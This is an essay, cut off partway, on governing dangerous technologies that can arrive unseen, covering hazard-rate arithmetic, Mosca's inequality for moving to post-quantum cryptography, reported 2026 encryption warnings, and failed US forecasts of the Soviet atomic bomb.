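# Governing a dangerous technology whose arrival cannot be seen

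## What it means for a dangerous technology to have no visible arrival date

A dangerous technology arrives when someone can first use its dangerous capability, whether or not anyone else knows. Governments that expect such a technology have to decide when to start protecting themselves, how much to spend, what to forbid and whom to watch. Most of their methods for making these decisions assume that they know the arrival date or will at least notice when the technology arrives, but neither assumption is safe for several of the most dangerous technologies.

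Arrival in this sense can come long before anyone demonstrates the capability. South Africa built six nuclear weapons, most of them in the 1980s, without a test explosion. Foreign intelligence services suspected the programme, but the government confirmed it only in 1993, after dismantling the weapons. The detection lag is the time between an arrival and its discovery by outsiders. For the general public, it was more than ten years in this case.

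### Three kinds of timing

The Year 2000 computer fault, or Y2K, had a date known in advance. Many older programs stored the year as two digits, so at midnight on 31 December 1999 they would take the new year for 1900. Even so, the US government started slowly. In May 1997 only 21 percent of the critical systems in the 24 main federal departments and agencies were ready, according to GAO's *Year 2000 Computing Challenge* (2000), a review by the audit office of Congress. Attention rose as the date came closer, and by December 1999 the figure was 99.9 percent. *Y2K Aftermath* (2000), from the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem, estimates that the country spent about $100 billion in all, and the failures that followed were minor.

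The Year 2000 computer fault had a known date, but nobody knew how bad it would be. In February 1999 the Senate Special Committee on the Year 2000 Technology Problem (1999) admitted that it could not predict what would happen on 1 January. Around the same time analysts expected 2 to 3 percent of the chips embedded in machinery to fail, but tests late in the year pointed to 0.001 percent, so the earlier figure was at least two thousand times too high. Officials could still plan backwards from the date. John Koskinen, who ran the federal effort, described it in Government Executive's *The Response to the Y2K Challenge Offers Lessons for the Pandemic* (2020) as a challenge with an "immutable deadline". The Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) could put some 800 people on duty for the changeover and then send them home, and the Senate committee could close down two months later. The changeover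 also tested the preparations, though imperfectly. Countries that had done far less also came through with little trouble, so people could still question whether the spending had been necessary. The committee judged that it had been, and pointed out that the latecomers had learned from the leaders' repairs.

Neither the USGS, the US government's geological survey, nor any other group of scientists has ever predicted a major earthquake. They can only give the probability of one in a certain area within a certain number of years. But an earthquake is obvious when it happens. Builders have to strengthen houses beforehand, while rescue teams, emergency powers and insurance payments can wait until one happens.

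When a dangerous technology has no visible arrival date, the agencies governing it have neither a deadline to prepare for nor an alarm to respond to. Clay Hollister, FEMA's chief information officer, described a similar problem in computer security. He told Nextgov's *Lessons learned* (2000) that the nature, instigator and timing of a security threat were all "vaporous", which made it much harder to manage than Y2K. An agency that plans to act once the technology arrives may never act, because it may not notice the arrival.

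### The hazard rate

For events with a random date, the basic quantity is the hazard rate, the chance per unit of time that the event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. Suppose the rate is constant and call it λ. To find the chance that nothing happens in t years, cut the period into n short slices. Each slice passes quietly with a probability of about 1 − λt/n, and all of them do with a probability of (1 − λt/n)ⁿ, which approaches e^(−λt) as the slices get shorter. The chance of arrival within t years is therefore

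P = 1 − e^(−λt).

At a rate λ of 5 percent a year, the chance of the event within ten years is 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 39 percent. It is less than 50 percent because adding 5 percent for each of the ten years would also count years after the event had happened. The expected wait is 1/λ, or 20 years, and the chance reaches 50 percent after about 14 years.

When the rate of arrival is constant, a year without an arrival does not shorten the expected wait. After ten such years, the expected wait is still 20 years from that point. Officials would therefore be wrong to say in year eleven that the technology is overdue, or that the ten quiet years have shown the worry to be unfounded.

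Real hazards can change over time. USGS's *Earthquake outlook for the San Francisco Bay region 2014–2043* (2016) gave a 72 percent chance of an earthquake of magnitude 6.7 or more in the region before 2043. In 2026 the survey recalculated the chance for the next thirty years as 74.1 percent, according to The Inertia. *Odds of major earthquake striking Bay Area in next 30 years increasing* (White, 2026) attributes the rise to stress building up in the faults as more time passed without a large earthquake. Spread evenly over thirty years, the two figures correspond to hazard rates of roughly 4.2 and 4.5 percent a year. The hazard from a technology may likewise rise as money and knowledge accumulate.

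Quiet years can also change an observer's estimate of an unknown rate. An analyst might start out thinking that rates of 1 percent and 10 percent a year are equally likely. Ten quiet years are much more probable under the lower rate, so after them the analyst should put the chance of the higher rate at about 29 percent. The average estimate then falls from 5.5 to 3.6 percent a year.

This arithmetic assumes that outsiders would notice the technology's arrival. Suppose that the hazard is 5 percent a year, that outsiders would notice an arrival only half the time, and that ten years pass without a sign. The chance that the technology arrived and they missed it was 0.39 × 0.5, or 0.195, and the chance that it did not arrive was 0.61. Given that they saw no sign, the probability that the technology is already here is 0.195 / (0.195 + 0.61), or about 24 percent. If outsiders had no way to notice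 an arrival, ten years without a sign would not change their estimate, which would stay at 39 percent.

### Why an arrival goes unseen

Four causes take away the date or hide the event, and they do not all work in the same way.

Even the people who develop a technology can find its progress hard to predict. When the physicist Leo Szilard warned the US government about nuclear weapons in 1939, he could not have said that the first would be ready to test in six years. *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?*, a page on the website of an advocacy book about the dangers of AI, gives this example and another: Wilbur Wright thought powered flight was a thousand years away a little more than two years before he and his brother flew. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that people in AI with similar training,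 in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions about timing. But a technology whose timing is uncertain can still arrive in plain view, as an earthquake does, and anyone standing on the beach near Kitty Hawk could see the Wrights' aircraft leave the ground.

Secrecy can hide a technology's arrival. Polish mathematicians first worked out how to read messages from the German army's Enigma cipher machine in the winter of 1932–33, and British codebreakers later built on their work. Germany went on using Enigma until 1945, and most of the public learned that it had been broken only in the 1970s. The codebreakers had strong reason to keep quiet, since the German army would have changed its ciphers if it had known. Commercial secrecy has a similar effect, though the motives are weaker. OpenAI's (2025) account of its revised contract with Microsoft includes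 "models intended for internal deployment or research only" in its list of confidential research, and outsiders may never see such models. Sarma and colleagues expect competition to make AI laboratories reluctant to share measurements of how far AI already automates their own research, and they consider guesses from indirect signals far less reliable.

A dangerous technology can arrive unseen without anyone hiding it if the work is scattered widely enough. By 2011, two teams, one in Rotterdam and one in Wisconsin, had separately engineered viruses derived from H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets, the usual stand-in for people in flu research. Both teams planned to publish, but the US government's biosecurity advisers reviewed the results only after the experiments were over and the papers had gone to journals. An outsider would have had to know which of the world's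 many flu laboratories to ask to learn of the work sooner. When work is scattered, different groups may also hold different parts of a capability, which then arrives when someone combines them.

The remaining cause is disagreement about what would count as arrival. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) roughly means a machine that matches people across most kinds of mental work, but according to a column in the Taipei Times (2025), leading figures in the field define it very differently. Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Sam Altman of OpenAI mean work at the level of a Nobel Prize, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind means thinking like a human in all respects, and Elon Musk means being smarter than the smartest human.

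Microsoft and OpenAI once agreed in a contract that Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology when OpenAI achieved AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the wording. OpenAI's 2018 charter defined AGI as systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to press reports, a 2023 agreement set the threshold at systems able to generate about $100 billion in profit for early investors. From October 2025, an independent panel of experts was to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. In April 2026 Microsoft announced new terms, with a licence that runs through 2032 and payments from OpenAI that run through 2030, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes that phrase to mean that the clause is dead. Microsoft presented the new terms as a gain in predictability. If Willison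 is right, two companies with billions of dollars at stake, and with far better access to the technology than any regulator has, gave up on recognising the arrival of AGI and used fixed dates instead.

Some researchers conclude that there is no event to recognise. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AGI is not a milestone*, published in AI Snake Oil, argues that AGI marks no sudden change in AI systems or their effects on the world, so a company's declaration that it had built AGI would give nobody a reason to act. Shehu's *Beyond the AGI Spectacle* expects people to recognise AGI only in retrospect, after institutions have handed over many small decisions to systems they can no longer check. These arguments are persuasive against the broad label but less so against a narrow capability, such as the ability to break a particular cipher, which somebody either has or lacks. Toner's *The term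 AGI is almost useless* (2026) recommends naming a specific milestone, such as AI research and development done entirely without people. A government that wants to watch for an arrival has to do the same, and even then it will meet borderline cases.

The causes need different remedies. Inspection can overcome concealment, but even an inspector with access to every laboratory could not report an arrival that nobody had defined.

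### Collingridge's dilemma

The British scholar David Collingridge described the general problem of timing in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). He argued that a technology is easy to steer in its early stages, but people then know too little about its harms to justify steering it. Once the harms are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in *Technology and Control under (Moral) Uncertainty*). The car was one of his examples. In 1908 a government could have changed its design and use without much trouble, but nobody could foresee the air pollution. By the time people could, industries and whole cities depended on the car as it was. Writers on AI policy often add the "pacing problem", which *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) describes as a structural inability of legal institutions to keep up with technological change.

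Regulators have controlled dangerous technologies in the past, though the dilemma, taken literally, would make this impossible. Collingridge himself did not think it insurmountable, as *If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes, and favoured rules that adapt to new evidence. The legal scholar Edward Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, reviews four decades of environmental and safety regulation and finds many successes. Often the technology was new but the way it did harm was familiar, as with the smoke from a new kind of engine. The risks of civil aviation and nuclear power were hard to calculate, but they were confined to a limited number of facilities or standard designs, where competent operators could build in several layers of safety. Regulators usually started late but caught up. Parson cautions that catching up works only where nature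 can withstand the damage without collapsing suddenly or beyond repair.

Catching up also works only when people can see the technology they need to control. Regulators could count cars and measure smog, and each year of growth strengthened the case for control. In Collingridge's account, people do eventually learn what they need to know, though too late. When a technology arrives unseen, it can become hard to control just as quickly, while outsiders learn nothing new. Its holder builds on it, rivals copy it or interests form around it, and outsiders still believe it is early enough to wait with little risk.

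The lack of a visible arrival also helps those who want to delay action. Parson cites work by Ludwig, Hilborn and Walters on fisheries and other natural resources, where the safe level of use is uncertain and political pressure pushes people towards optimistic estimates. A hidden technology leaves more room for such optimism than a fishery does, because a shrinking catch eventually shows that the optimists were wrong. People who prepared early for Y2K could at least point to 1 January 2000, but those who prepare for a hidden arrival may have to keep their funding for decades with nothing to show that they were right.

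### Four technologies

Nuclear weapons provide the longest record of governing a dangerous technology. A bomb needs highly enriched uranium or plutonium, and the plants that make them are large enough for inspectors to look for. The same plants can also make fuel for power stations, so the dispute is often about how quickly a state could switch from making fuel to making bomb material.

Biological research leaves fewer traces, because it may need only an ordinary laboratory. Much of it is dual-use, meaning the same experiment may help make a vaccine or a weapon. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty banning biological weapons but kept a very large secret weapons programme going through the 1980s.

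The expected danger in code-breaking is a quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to do certain calculations far faster than ordinary computers. A large enough one would let its owner read messages protected by much of the encryption in common use, and governments have begun to replace that encryption in advance.

Advanced AI is the most recent of the four and the fastest to change. The frontier developers, the few companies that build the most capable models, train them with very large amounts of compute, meaning specialised chips and the time to run them. Outsiders can see the data centres more easily than they can judge what the models inside can do, and the developers themselves often find out only by testing a model after training it.

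## Working out how early preparation must begin

Replacing the encryption that protects a country's communications takes years, so organisations have to start before anyone has a machine that can break it. The mathematician Michele Mosca proposed a rule for working out how early to start, based on comparing three lengths of time. People have mostly used the rule to prepare for code-breaking, but it applies to any protective measure with a long lead time.

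### Mosca's inequality

To communicate privately over the internet, two computers must first agree on a secret key, even though others may be listening. They do this with public-key cryptography, which relies on calculations that are easy to do but, as far as anyone knows, impractically slow for today's computers to reverse. RSA, a widely used method, relies on the difficulty of splitting a very large number into its two prime factors. Elliptic-curve cryptography relies on a different problem, but a large enough quantum computer could solve both. In *Cybersecurity in an era with quantum computers*, Mosca (2015) argued that the world had to replace these methods before such a machine existed, and sooner still in systems with long-lasting secrets.

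Suppose that data must stay secret for x years, that replacing the encryption takes y years, and that the first quantum computer able to break the old encryption is z years away. An organisation that starts today will go on sending some messages under the old encryption for y years, and the last of them must stay secret until x + y years from now. If

x + y > z,

an eavesdropper will be able to read some of the messages while they still matter. A hospital might have to keep patients' records secret for 10 years and need 7 years to replace its encryption. If the machine is 12 years away, the hospital is late by 10 + 7 − 12, or 5 years, and everything it sends under the old encryption from year 2 to year 7 will become readable too soon. It could have avoided this only by starting five years ago.

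The secrecy period x belongs in the sum because an eavesdropper can copy encrypted messages today and keep them until a machine can read them. Security specialists call this "harvest now, decrypt later". The NSA, the US agency that breaks foreign codes and protects the government's own, said in December 2026 that adversaries were already doing it. New encryption can't protect copies others already hold. If a spy copies a message in 2027 and the machine arrives in 2036, the owner will have lost control of the message nine years before the machine arrives.

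A digital signature lets a phone check that an update really came from its maker. For signatures, x is close to zero, because a forger needs the machine at the moment of forging and old recordings are of little use. But y can be very long. Some devices have the code and keys for checking signatures built into the hardware, and the NSA warns that these may be difficult or impossible to update after purchase. If a power company buys such a device now and runs it for fifteen years, y is fifteen years, unless the company buys new hardware early.

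Replacing cryptography is slow even where the hardware allows it, so an organisation without a replacement ready has no quick fix. The Global Risk Institute's *Quantum Computing* points out that a company can remove malware or patch a software bug once it finds one, but a new cryptographic foundation generally takes years to develop.

The inequality gives only a yes or a no, and it assumes that somebody recorded the messages and will bother to read them. The first machines would probably be slow. One estimate from Google, discussed below, allows up to a week to break a single RSA key, which would be only fifty or sixty keys a year, and many internet connections use a fresh key each time. A machine's owner would start with the most valuable targets, so the hospital's records would probably stay private for longer than the inequality suggests, but a foreign ministry's would not.

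### Putting a probability on being late

Nobody knows z, but Mosca and Piani surveyed 26 experts about it for *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2025*. The experts expected a code-breaking machine sooner than respondents to earlier editions had. The survey's estimate of the chance of one within ten years was 28 to 49 percent, according to Digital Watch's *Experts warn of potential quantum disruption to blockchain security*. Mosca and Piani both work at evolutionQ, which specialises in protection against quantum computers, so they have an interest in the threat seeming urgent.

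The range comes from different ways of reading the experts' answers and is not a margin of error. Each expert picks a band of likelihood rather than a single figure. The previous edition, *Quantum Threat Timeline Report 2024* (Mosca and Piani, 2024), obtained about 34 percent by reading each band near its top, and about 19 percent by reading the same answers with more pessimism about the progress of quantum computing. The true chance could be higher or lower than both figures.

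If the hazard rate is constant, the ten-year figures also give the chance of a machine within any other period. If the chance of a machine within ten years is 28 percent, the chance of ten years without one is 0.72. The chance of 17 years without one is 0.72 raised to the power 17/10, or 0.57, so the hospital has a 43 percent chance of being late. If the ten-year chance is 49 percent, the chance of being late is 1 − 0.51^1.7, or 68 percent. The hazard rates in the two cases are 3.3 and 6.7 percent a year.

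| Secrecy needed (x) | Replacement time (y) | Chance of being late |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 2 years | 9–18% |
| none (signatures) | 7 years | 21–38% |
| 10 years | 3 years | 35–58% |
| 10 years | 7 years | 43–68% |
| 25 years | 7 years | 65–88% |

These figures are an illustration, not a forecast, but they show why planning around a single date is misleading. At the lower hazard rate, the machine has an even chance of arriving within 21 years, so an official who took that as the date would conclude that the hospital had four years to spare. At the higher rate, the same point comes after about ten years, which would make the hospital seven years late. In both cases, the chance of being late is much too high to ignore. Cutting the replacement time from seven years to three lowers that chance by only 8 to 10 percentage points, because messages the hospital sends today already have a 28 to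 49 percent chance of becoming readable too soon.

The hazard is probably not constant. The more optimistic reading of the 2024 edition gave a 14 percent chance within five years and 34 percent within ten. A constant hazard that reached 34 percent in ten years would give 19 percent in the first five, so the experts evidently expected the hazard to rise. Mosca did too. Utimaco's *What is the Mosca-theorem?* quotes his April 2015 forecast of a 1 in 7 chance that a quantum computer would break some important public-key method by 2026, and a 1 in 2 chance by 2031. That implies a hazard of about 1.4 percent a year up to 2026 and nearly 11 percent a year afterwards. If the hazard does rise this way, the constant-rate calculation overstates the danger in the next few years and understates it after the first ten, when the hospital's last messages have not yet expired.

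In the inequality, z is the time until the machine exists, even if the public learns of it later. The University of Waterloo's *What is quantum-safe security?* warns that, depending on the adversary, the decisive advances may not become public until it is too late. If the experts' answers describe open research and a secret programme is three years ahead of it, the hospital needs 20 safe years instead of 17, and its chance of being late rises to between 48 and 74 percent.

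### Falling estimates and closer deadlines

When a quantum computer can break RSA depends on how large a machine engineers can build and how large a machine the attack requires. Engineers measure size in qubits, the quantum counterpart of ordinary bits. Estimates of the number needed to break a standard 2,048-bit RSA key fell from a billion in 2012 to 20 million by 2019, according to *AI and encryption* (Membrey, 2026). In 2025 Google put it at under a million, with a running time of under a week. Membrey is chief research officer at ExpressVPN, which sells a service with the new encryption built in, but the estimates come from researchers. The best machines with low enough error rates have hundreds of qubits.

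A fall from a billion to a million in 13 years is a halving about every 16 months, and theorists achieved all of it on paper. Anyone who judged the danger by looking at the machines would have missed this progress. Observers may also have been tracking the wrong form of encryption. Shaw, in *Q Day Accelerated Timeline Across Wider Attack Surface*, argues that the field's use of RSA as its benchmark now looks "materially misguided", because recent work makes a common form of elliptic-curve encryption vulnerable much earlier.

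Governments have responded with fixed dates. NIST, the US standards institute, published its first standards for post-quantum cryptography, meaning encryption and signatures that should withstand a quantum computer, in 2024. It plans to phase out the vulnerable methods after 2030 and disallow them after 2035, Membrey reports. An executive order of June 2026 gave federal agencies until 2035 to finish the switch, but their most important systems need new methods for agreeing keys by 2030 and new signatures by 2031 (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). Putting keys first makes sense because spies can record messages to decrypt later, but gain little from recording signatures. Google had already moved its recommended date forward to 2029 (Sabin, 2026, *NSA urges immediate shift to safer, new encryption*).

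These dates may be too late. Under the same constant hazard, the chance that a machine arrives before the end of 2035 is between 26 and 45 percent. An agency that changes its keys by the end of 2030, and whose information must stay secret for ten years, has a 37 to 61 percent chance of being too late to protect it.

### The warnings of December 2026

On 2 December 2026 the NSA told the operators of national security systems, which carry classified and military information, to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography immediately. It said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected the security of some cryptographic systems in use. In a joint statement that day with the White House cyber office and the cybersecurity agency CISA, the NSA said these advances did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". Anthropic, Amazon, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and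 Oracle backed the call for a faster move in *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (Anthropic, 2026). *Governments, Tech Giants Urge Faster Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that British and Australian agencies also urged faster adoption.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI added that their researchers had separately found the weaknesses in recent months while testing unreleased models. The weaknesses lay in the underlying mathematics and had always existed, but they did not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies had consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when, and were not publishing their methods or the exact dates of discovery.

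The public therefore knew that at least two companies had found something, and that the remedy was to adopt the new standards. It did not know which methods the discoveries weakened, how much an attack would cost, or whether an attacker would need a quantum computer. Some people tried to work it out from fragments, which *Silence at NIST, Panic on X* (Soghoian, 2026) collects. Matthew Prince, the head of Cloudflare, had attended a briefing and advised everyone to assume that the discoveries affected both RSA and elliptic curves. Filippo Valsorda, who maintains a widely used cryptography library, inferred from the methods the NSA wanted removed that an ordinary computer might be able to attack common 256-bit elliptic curves. The security writer Bruce Schneier had heard from a source that one of these curves was "broken", a word that cryptographers apply to much smaller weaknesses than most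 people would. Rob Joyce, formerly of the NSA, thought people were reading too much into the advice.

The NSA's guidance gives some support to the narrower readings. Matishak and Martin point out that it does not describe the listed methods as broken, and that none of them had been approved for national security systems anyway. The guidance also suggests RSA with longer keys, of 3,072 bits, as a stopgap for systems that cannot change yet. An agency that knew of a practical attack on RSA in general would hardly recommend that. Some of the press went much further than the agency, as in the headline *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026). *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) cites experts who saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption, but they spoke before Anthropic and OpenAI confirmed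 the weaknesses.

Outsiders cannot calculate the detection lag without the dates of discovery, and they cannot tell who else knows about the weaknesses. Any capable mathematician could have found weaknesses that had always existed, and Soghoian notes that only people with access to classified information can tell whether the NSA found them first. The same uncertainty applies to other states' code-breakers.

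The old encryption could also fail without a quantum computer, which matters for Mosca's inequality. The experts in the survey estimated only when a quantum computer would arrive, so their figures leave out a mathematical shortcut that works on ordinary computers. If the two dangers are independent, their hazard rates add. If such a shortcut had an illustrative hazard of 2 percent a year, the hospital's chance of being late would rise from 43–68 percent to 59–77 percent.

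A warning without details was enough for an organisation to decide to start, but not to decide which systems to change first. NIST (2026) gave the general advice to start with high-risk and critical systems. It also called for new projections of how long the old methods would remain adequate, and Soghoian reports that a faster phase-out schedule is coming. Anthropic and OpenAI, which knew the details, brought the replacement of their own encryption forward from several years away to the first half of 2027.

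### What early preparation costs

Waiting lets organisations change their encryption when they replace old equipment anyway, and learn from others' mistakes, as latecomers did before the year 2000. At an interest rate of 5 percent, a year's delay also saves 5 percent of the replacement cost. But the hospital then sends another year of messages under the old encryption, and these have a 43 to 68 percent chance of becoming readable too soon. If someone is certain to record the messages, the delay loses money when the damage from exposing a year's worth exceeds about a tenth of the replacement cost. If the chance of a recording is only one in ten, the damage has to exceed roughly the whole cost before the delay loses money.

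The case for an early start is therefore strong for a foreign ministry and weak for a shop whose customers' orders are of no interest to spies. The shop still has to protect its payments and software updates from forgery, but x is zero for these, so it has more time. For possible losses across finance as a whole, Allianz's *Cracking finance* cites a Bank for International Settlements estimate of more than 1 percent of GDP over 15 to 20 years. It also cites a severe scenario from the Hudson Institute, a US think tank, with losses of up to $3.3 trillion in six quarters. Both figures depend on assumptions about attacks that nobody has yet seen.

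Waiting too long makes the replacement riskier. Soghoian fears an upgrade on the scale of the Year 2000 repairs but without the years of planning and testing. He worries that hurried changes could take down important systems. Much of the early work also takes little effort compared with the replacement. The NSA's first step is an inventory of where an organisation uses public-key cryptography, which the organisation will need whenever it makes the change.

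### Doubts about the new encryption

A more serious objection is that the replacement may fail too. On 30 November 2026, two days before the NSA's warning, Anthropic published results on lattice cryptography, the basis of NIST's main new standards. A lattice is a regular grid of points, here in hundreds of dimensions, and the encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the grid point nearest to a given position. NIST's standards use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic pattern makes them more efficient. Unreleased versions of Anthropic's model Claude found a way for a quantum computer to exploit that pattern. Matishak and Martin quote the company as saying that the results "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices" but have no practical consequences for today's systems. These results are separate from the weaknesses that Anthropic and OpenAI reported privately.

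Outside cryptographers had been examining the results since 16 November. CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), from a newly formed review group, explains that the attack is quasi-polynomial. For a fixed number of structured components, it takes about n^(c log n) steps, where n is the size of each component and c is a constant. Cryptographers had expected growth closer to exponential. If n^(log₂ n) and 2^n serve as simple stand-ins for the two growth rates, doubling n from 256 to 512 multiplies the first by 2^17 and the second by 2^256. Making the components larger would therefore add much less security than people had believed.

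At the sizes in use, the attack is far less efficient than older ones that are themselves impractical. CIRG estimates that it would need far more than 2^1000 quantum operations to break even the smallest versions of the standards. The standards also gain strength by adding components while n stays fixed at 256, so the finding about large n does not apply to them directly. CIRG expects improvements to the attack soon, and says the question is whether they will make real systems easier to break. Anthropic said it had found no better attack on unstructured lattices, which are less efficient, and some of its other results strengthen the theory behind them. CIRG counts both as evidence in favour of unstructured lattices.

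CIRG still recommends going ahead, because a quantum computer could break the old encryption with far fewer resources than the new attack needs. While an organisation waits for a perfect replacement, spies can keep recording the secrets it sends under the weaker protection. Switching now may mean paying for a second replacement later, but no later replacement can protect messages that have already been recorded.

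A common response to doubts about the new encryption is to use it together with the old, in a hybrid. The two computers agree on one key by the old method and another by the new, then combine them, so an eavesdropper has to break both methods. If the old method has a 43 percent chance of failing in time, the new one has a 10 percent chance, and the failures are independent, the chance that both fail is about 4 percent. If the failures tend to happen together, the chance is higher, but it cannot exceed 10 percent.

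But a hybrid of old and new encryption protects less against Anthropic's attack than these figures suggest. The attack needs a large quantum computer, which could also break RSA and elliptic curves, so the old layer would add nothing. The old layer would help if someone found a way to break the new encryption on an ordinary computer, provided the private discoveries had not weakened the old layer too. CIRG therefore recommends hybrids built on different mathematical foundations, and urges NIST to standardise more alternatives even if they are less efficient. It also recommends systems in which engineers can replace a method quickly.

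### Other measures with long lead times

Mosca's inequality applies to other dangers with a small change in its terms. Here y is the lead time of the measure, z is the time until arrival, and x is how many years before arrival the measure must be in place to prevent the harm. For a stock of protective masks, x is zero, because they only have to be ready on the day. For published research, x can be large. Once a laboratory has published a method for making a virus spread more easily, anyone can keep the paper until the equipment to use it becomes cheap. A limit on publication therefore has to be in force years before then, just as encryption has to change before a quantum computer that can break it exists.

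Officials can safely wait for a sign of the danger only if the warning time is longer than x + y. The same condition applies to a rule that takes effect only when triggered by such a sign. If the first sign comes after the arrival, the warning time is negative. If a code-breaking machine stays secret for three years and the hospital starts replacing its encryption only when the machine becomes public, the machine's owner can read everything the hospital sent that someone recorded, from ten years before the arrival until ten years after it.

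Without a reliable sign, officials have to choose how large a chance of being late they will accept. With a constant hazard rate λ, keeping that chance below p requires

x + y < −ln(1 − p) / λ.

At a hazard of 5 percent a year, a 10 percent limit on the chance of being late leaves only 2.1 years. A measure that takes seven years has a 30 percent chance of being late even if it starts today and x is zero.

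If the rate of arrival is constant, a year without an arrival does not shorten the expected wait. A measure that will be worth taking next year is therefore already worth taking this year, as long as its cost stays the same. Delay needs another reason, for example that the measure will soon become cheaper, that better information is coming, or that the hazard is low now and will rise later.

Governments can't control z, so they often do better to shorten y. In cryptography this means "agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another without rebuilding the system around it. *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) treats agility as a better measure of readiness than faith in any single algorithm. The NSA advises buyers to choose equipment with spare memory and processing power for future algorithms. A health ministry can do something similar by keeping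 a vaccine factory staffed between epidemics, though it would be paying for capacity that may stand idle for years.

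## Estimating the arrival date and judging the estimate

Any plan to prepare early depends on an estimate of when the technology will arrive. Mosca and Piani got their estimate by asking experts. Forecasters can also extend a trend, add up the remaining steps, or gather intelligence on a particular programme, and most real estimates combine these methods.

### Ways of estimating an arrival

Forecasters who extend a trend assume that it will continue and that they know how far it has to go. The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, tries to predict when AI could replace all the programmers at a leading AI company. It used to do this by extending the trend in the length of programming tasks that AI can complete, as measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI models. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admit in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that nobody knows what task length would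 amount to full automation, and that people disagree about whether the trend is accelerating.

The group now prefers to extrapolate the trend in how much AI speeds up human programmers. Suppose AI makes them 1.5 times as fast, a gain of 0.5, and the gain doubles every six months. If full automation corresponds to a fivefold speed-up, the gain has to reach 4, which takes three doublings, or 18 months. If it corresponds to a twentyfold speed-up, the wait is about 31 months. The difference of about a year comes entirely from the guess about which speed-up corresponds to full automation.

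Using a survey to estimate timing means assuming that experts know something about it and that they all understand the question in the same way. In a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, discussed by Sarma and colleagues, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. Employers would need time to adopt the machines, but 69 years is a long time for that. The wording of the question alone can shift the answers by ten to fifteen years.

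A forecaster who estimates the arrival date by adding up the remaining steps needs a complete list of them and a guess at how long each will take. The estimate will be too early if the forecaster forgets a step and too late if the developers find a way around one.

Intelligence on a known programme can replace some of this guesswork with evidence about what its scientists are buying and building. But this works only if the intelligence agency has found the important parts of the programme and understands them. US intelligence had only part of that evidence when it tried to predict the date of the first Soviet atomic bomb.

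### The Soviet bomb

From July 1945 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, and its government wanted to know how long that would last. Gordin points out in *How Long Until Armageddon?* that predicting this was easier than forecasting AGI. There was one plausible rival and one technology, and the Americans already knew how the technology worked.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Expected date of a Soviet bomb |
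|---|---|---|
| Leo Szilard, physicist | October 1945 | about 1951 |
| General Leslie Groves, head of the US bomb project | November 1945 | 1960–65, more likely 1965 |
| Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz, physicists | 1946 | about 1951 |
| US intelligence | October 1946 | 1950–53 |
| Arthur Compton, physicist | May 1948 | 1952 at the earliest, perhaps after 1970 |
| US intelligence | July 1948 | most probably mid-1953, mid-1950 at the earliest |

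The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, earlier than any of these dates.

Groves knew more about building a bomb than anyone else, but his estimate was the worst in the table. He had asked American industrialists what the Soviet Union could manage. According to Houghton (2014), in *(W)Archives*, a DuPont executive told him that the Soviets would not "live long enough" to build a plant like the American one at Hanford, which made plutonium. Houghton calls Groves's mistake "mirror-imaging", assuming that a rival will do things the way one's own country did. Secret knowledge that the United States and its allies controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium also made Groves more confident.

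Gordin thinks Groves was right about the obstacles. Shortages of uranium and a ruined industry slowed the Soviet project most. But Stalin could force the whole economy to serve the project at the expense of civilians, and he had spies inside the American one. Groves knew about the spying but seems to have left it out of his estimates.

The official estimate got worse as analysts worked on it. *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb* (Steury, 2005) traces its changes, starting with the simple range of 1950 to 1953 in the table. In December 1947 the analysts doubted that the Soviets could produce a bomb before 1953. The CIA's *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project* (1948) gave President Truman mid-1950 as a "remotely possible" date and mid-1953 as the "most probable" one. The analysts last repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the Soviet test.

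The analysts had evidence that should have worried them. In January 1947 a source at a chemical plant in Soviet-occupied Germany reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of distilled calcium a month to the Soviet Union, while the whole United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Very pure calcium helps to separate uranium metal from its ore, and nobody could think of another use for so much of it. The shipments implied that the Soviets could be making up to 60 tons of uranium metal a month. The analysts thought Soviet mines could support far less than that, so they concluded that the programme was going badly. But they had based their mine estimates on pre-war geological surveys, and the Soviets had since begun to exploit deposits in the Urals.

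The analysts also gave too much weight to the absence of evidence. In a note on the July 1949 estimate, the State Department explained that the Soviets were producing heavy water, one of two materials that can control the reaction in a plutonium reactor, and that they could not have a bomb before mid-1951 if they used only heavy water. The alternative was very pure graphite, and there were "not even low grade rumors" that the Soviets were making any. The department conceded that a graphite reactor was still possible, and a graphite reactor did produce the plutonium for the first Soviet bomb.

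Many forecasters agreed on "five years", but Gordin argues that the agreement meant little because they rarely said whether they were predicting a working reactor, a first test or a stockpile. People who said "five years" in 1945 were still saying it in 1947 and 1949. A bomb project moves through a series of steps, so the expected wait should have shortened with each one the Soviets finished. An expected wait that never shortens would be correct if the hazard rate were constant.

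### How the Americans found out

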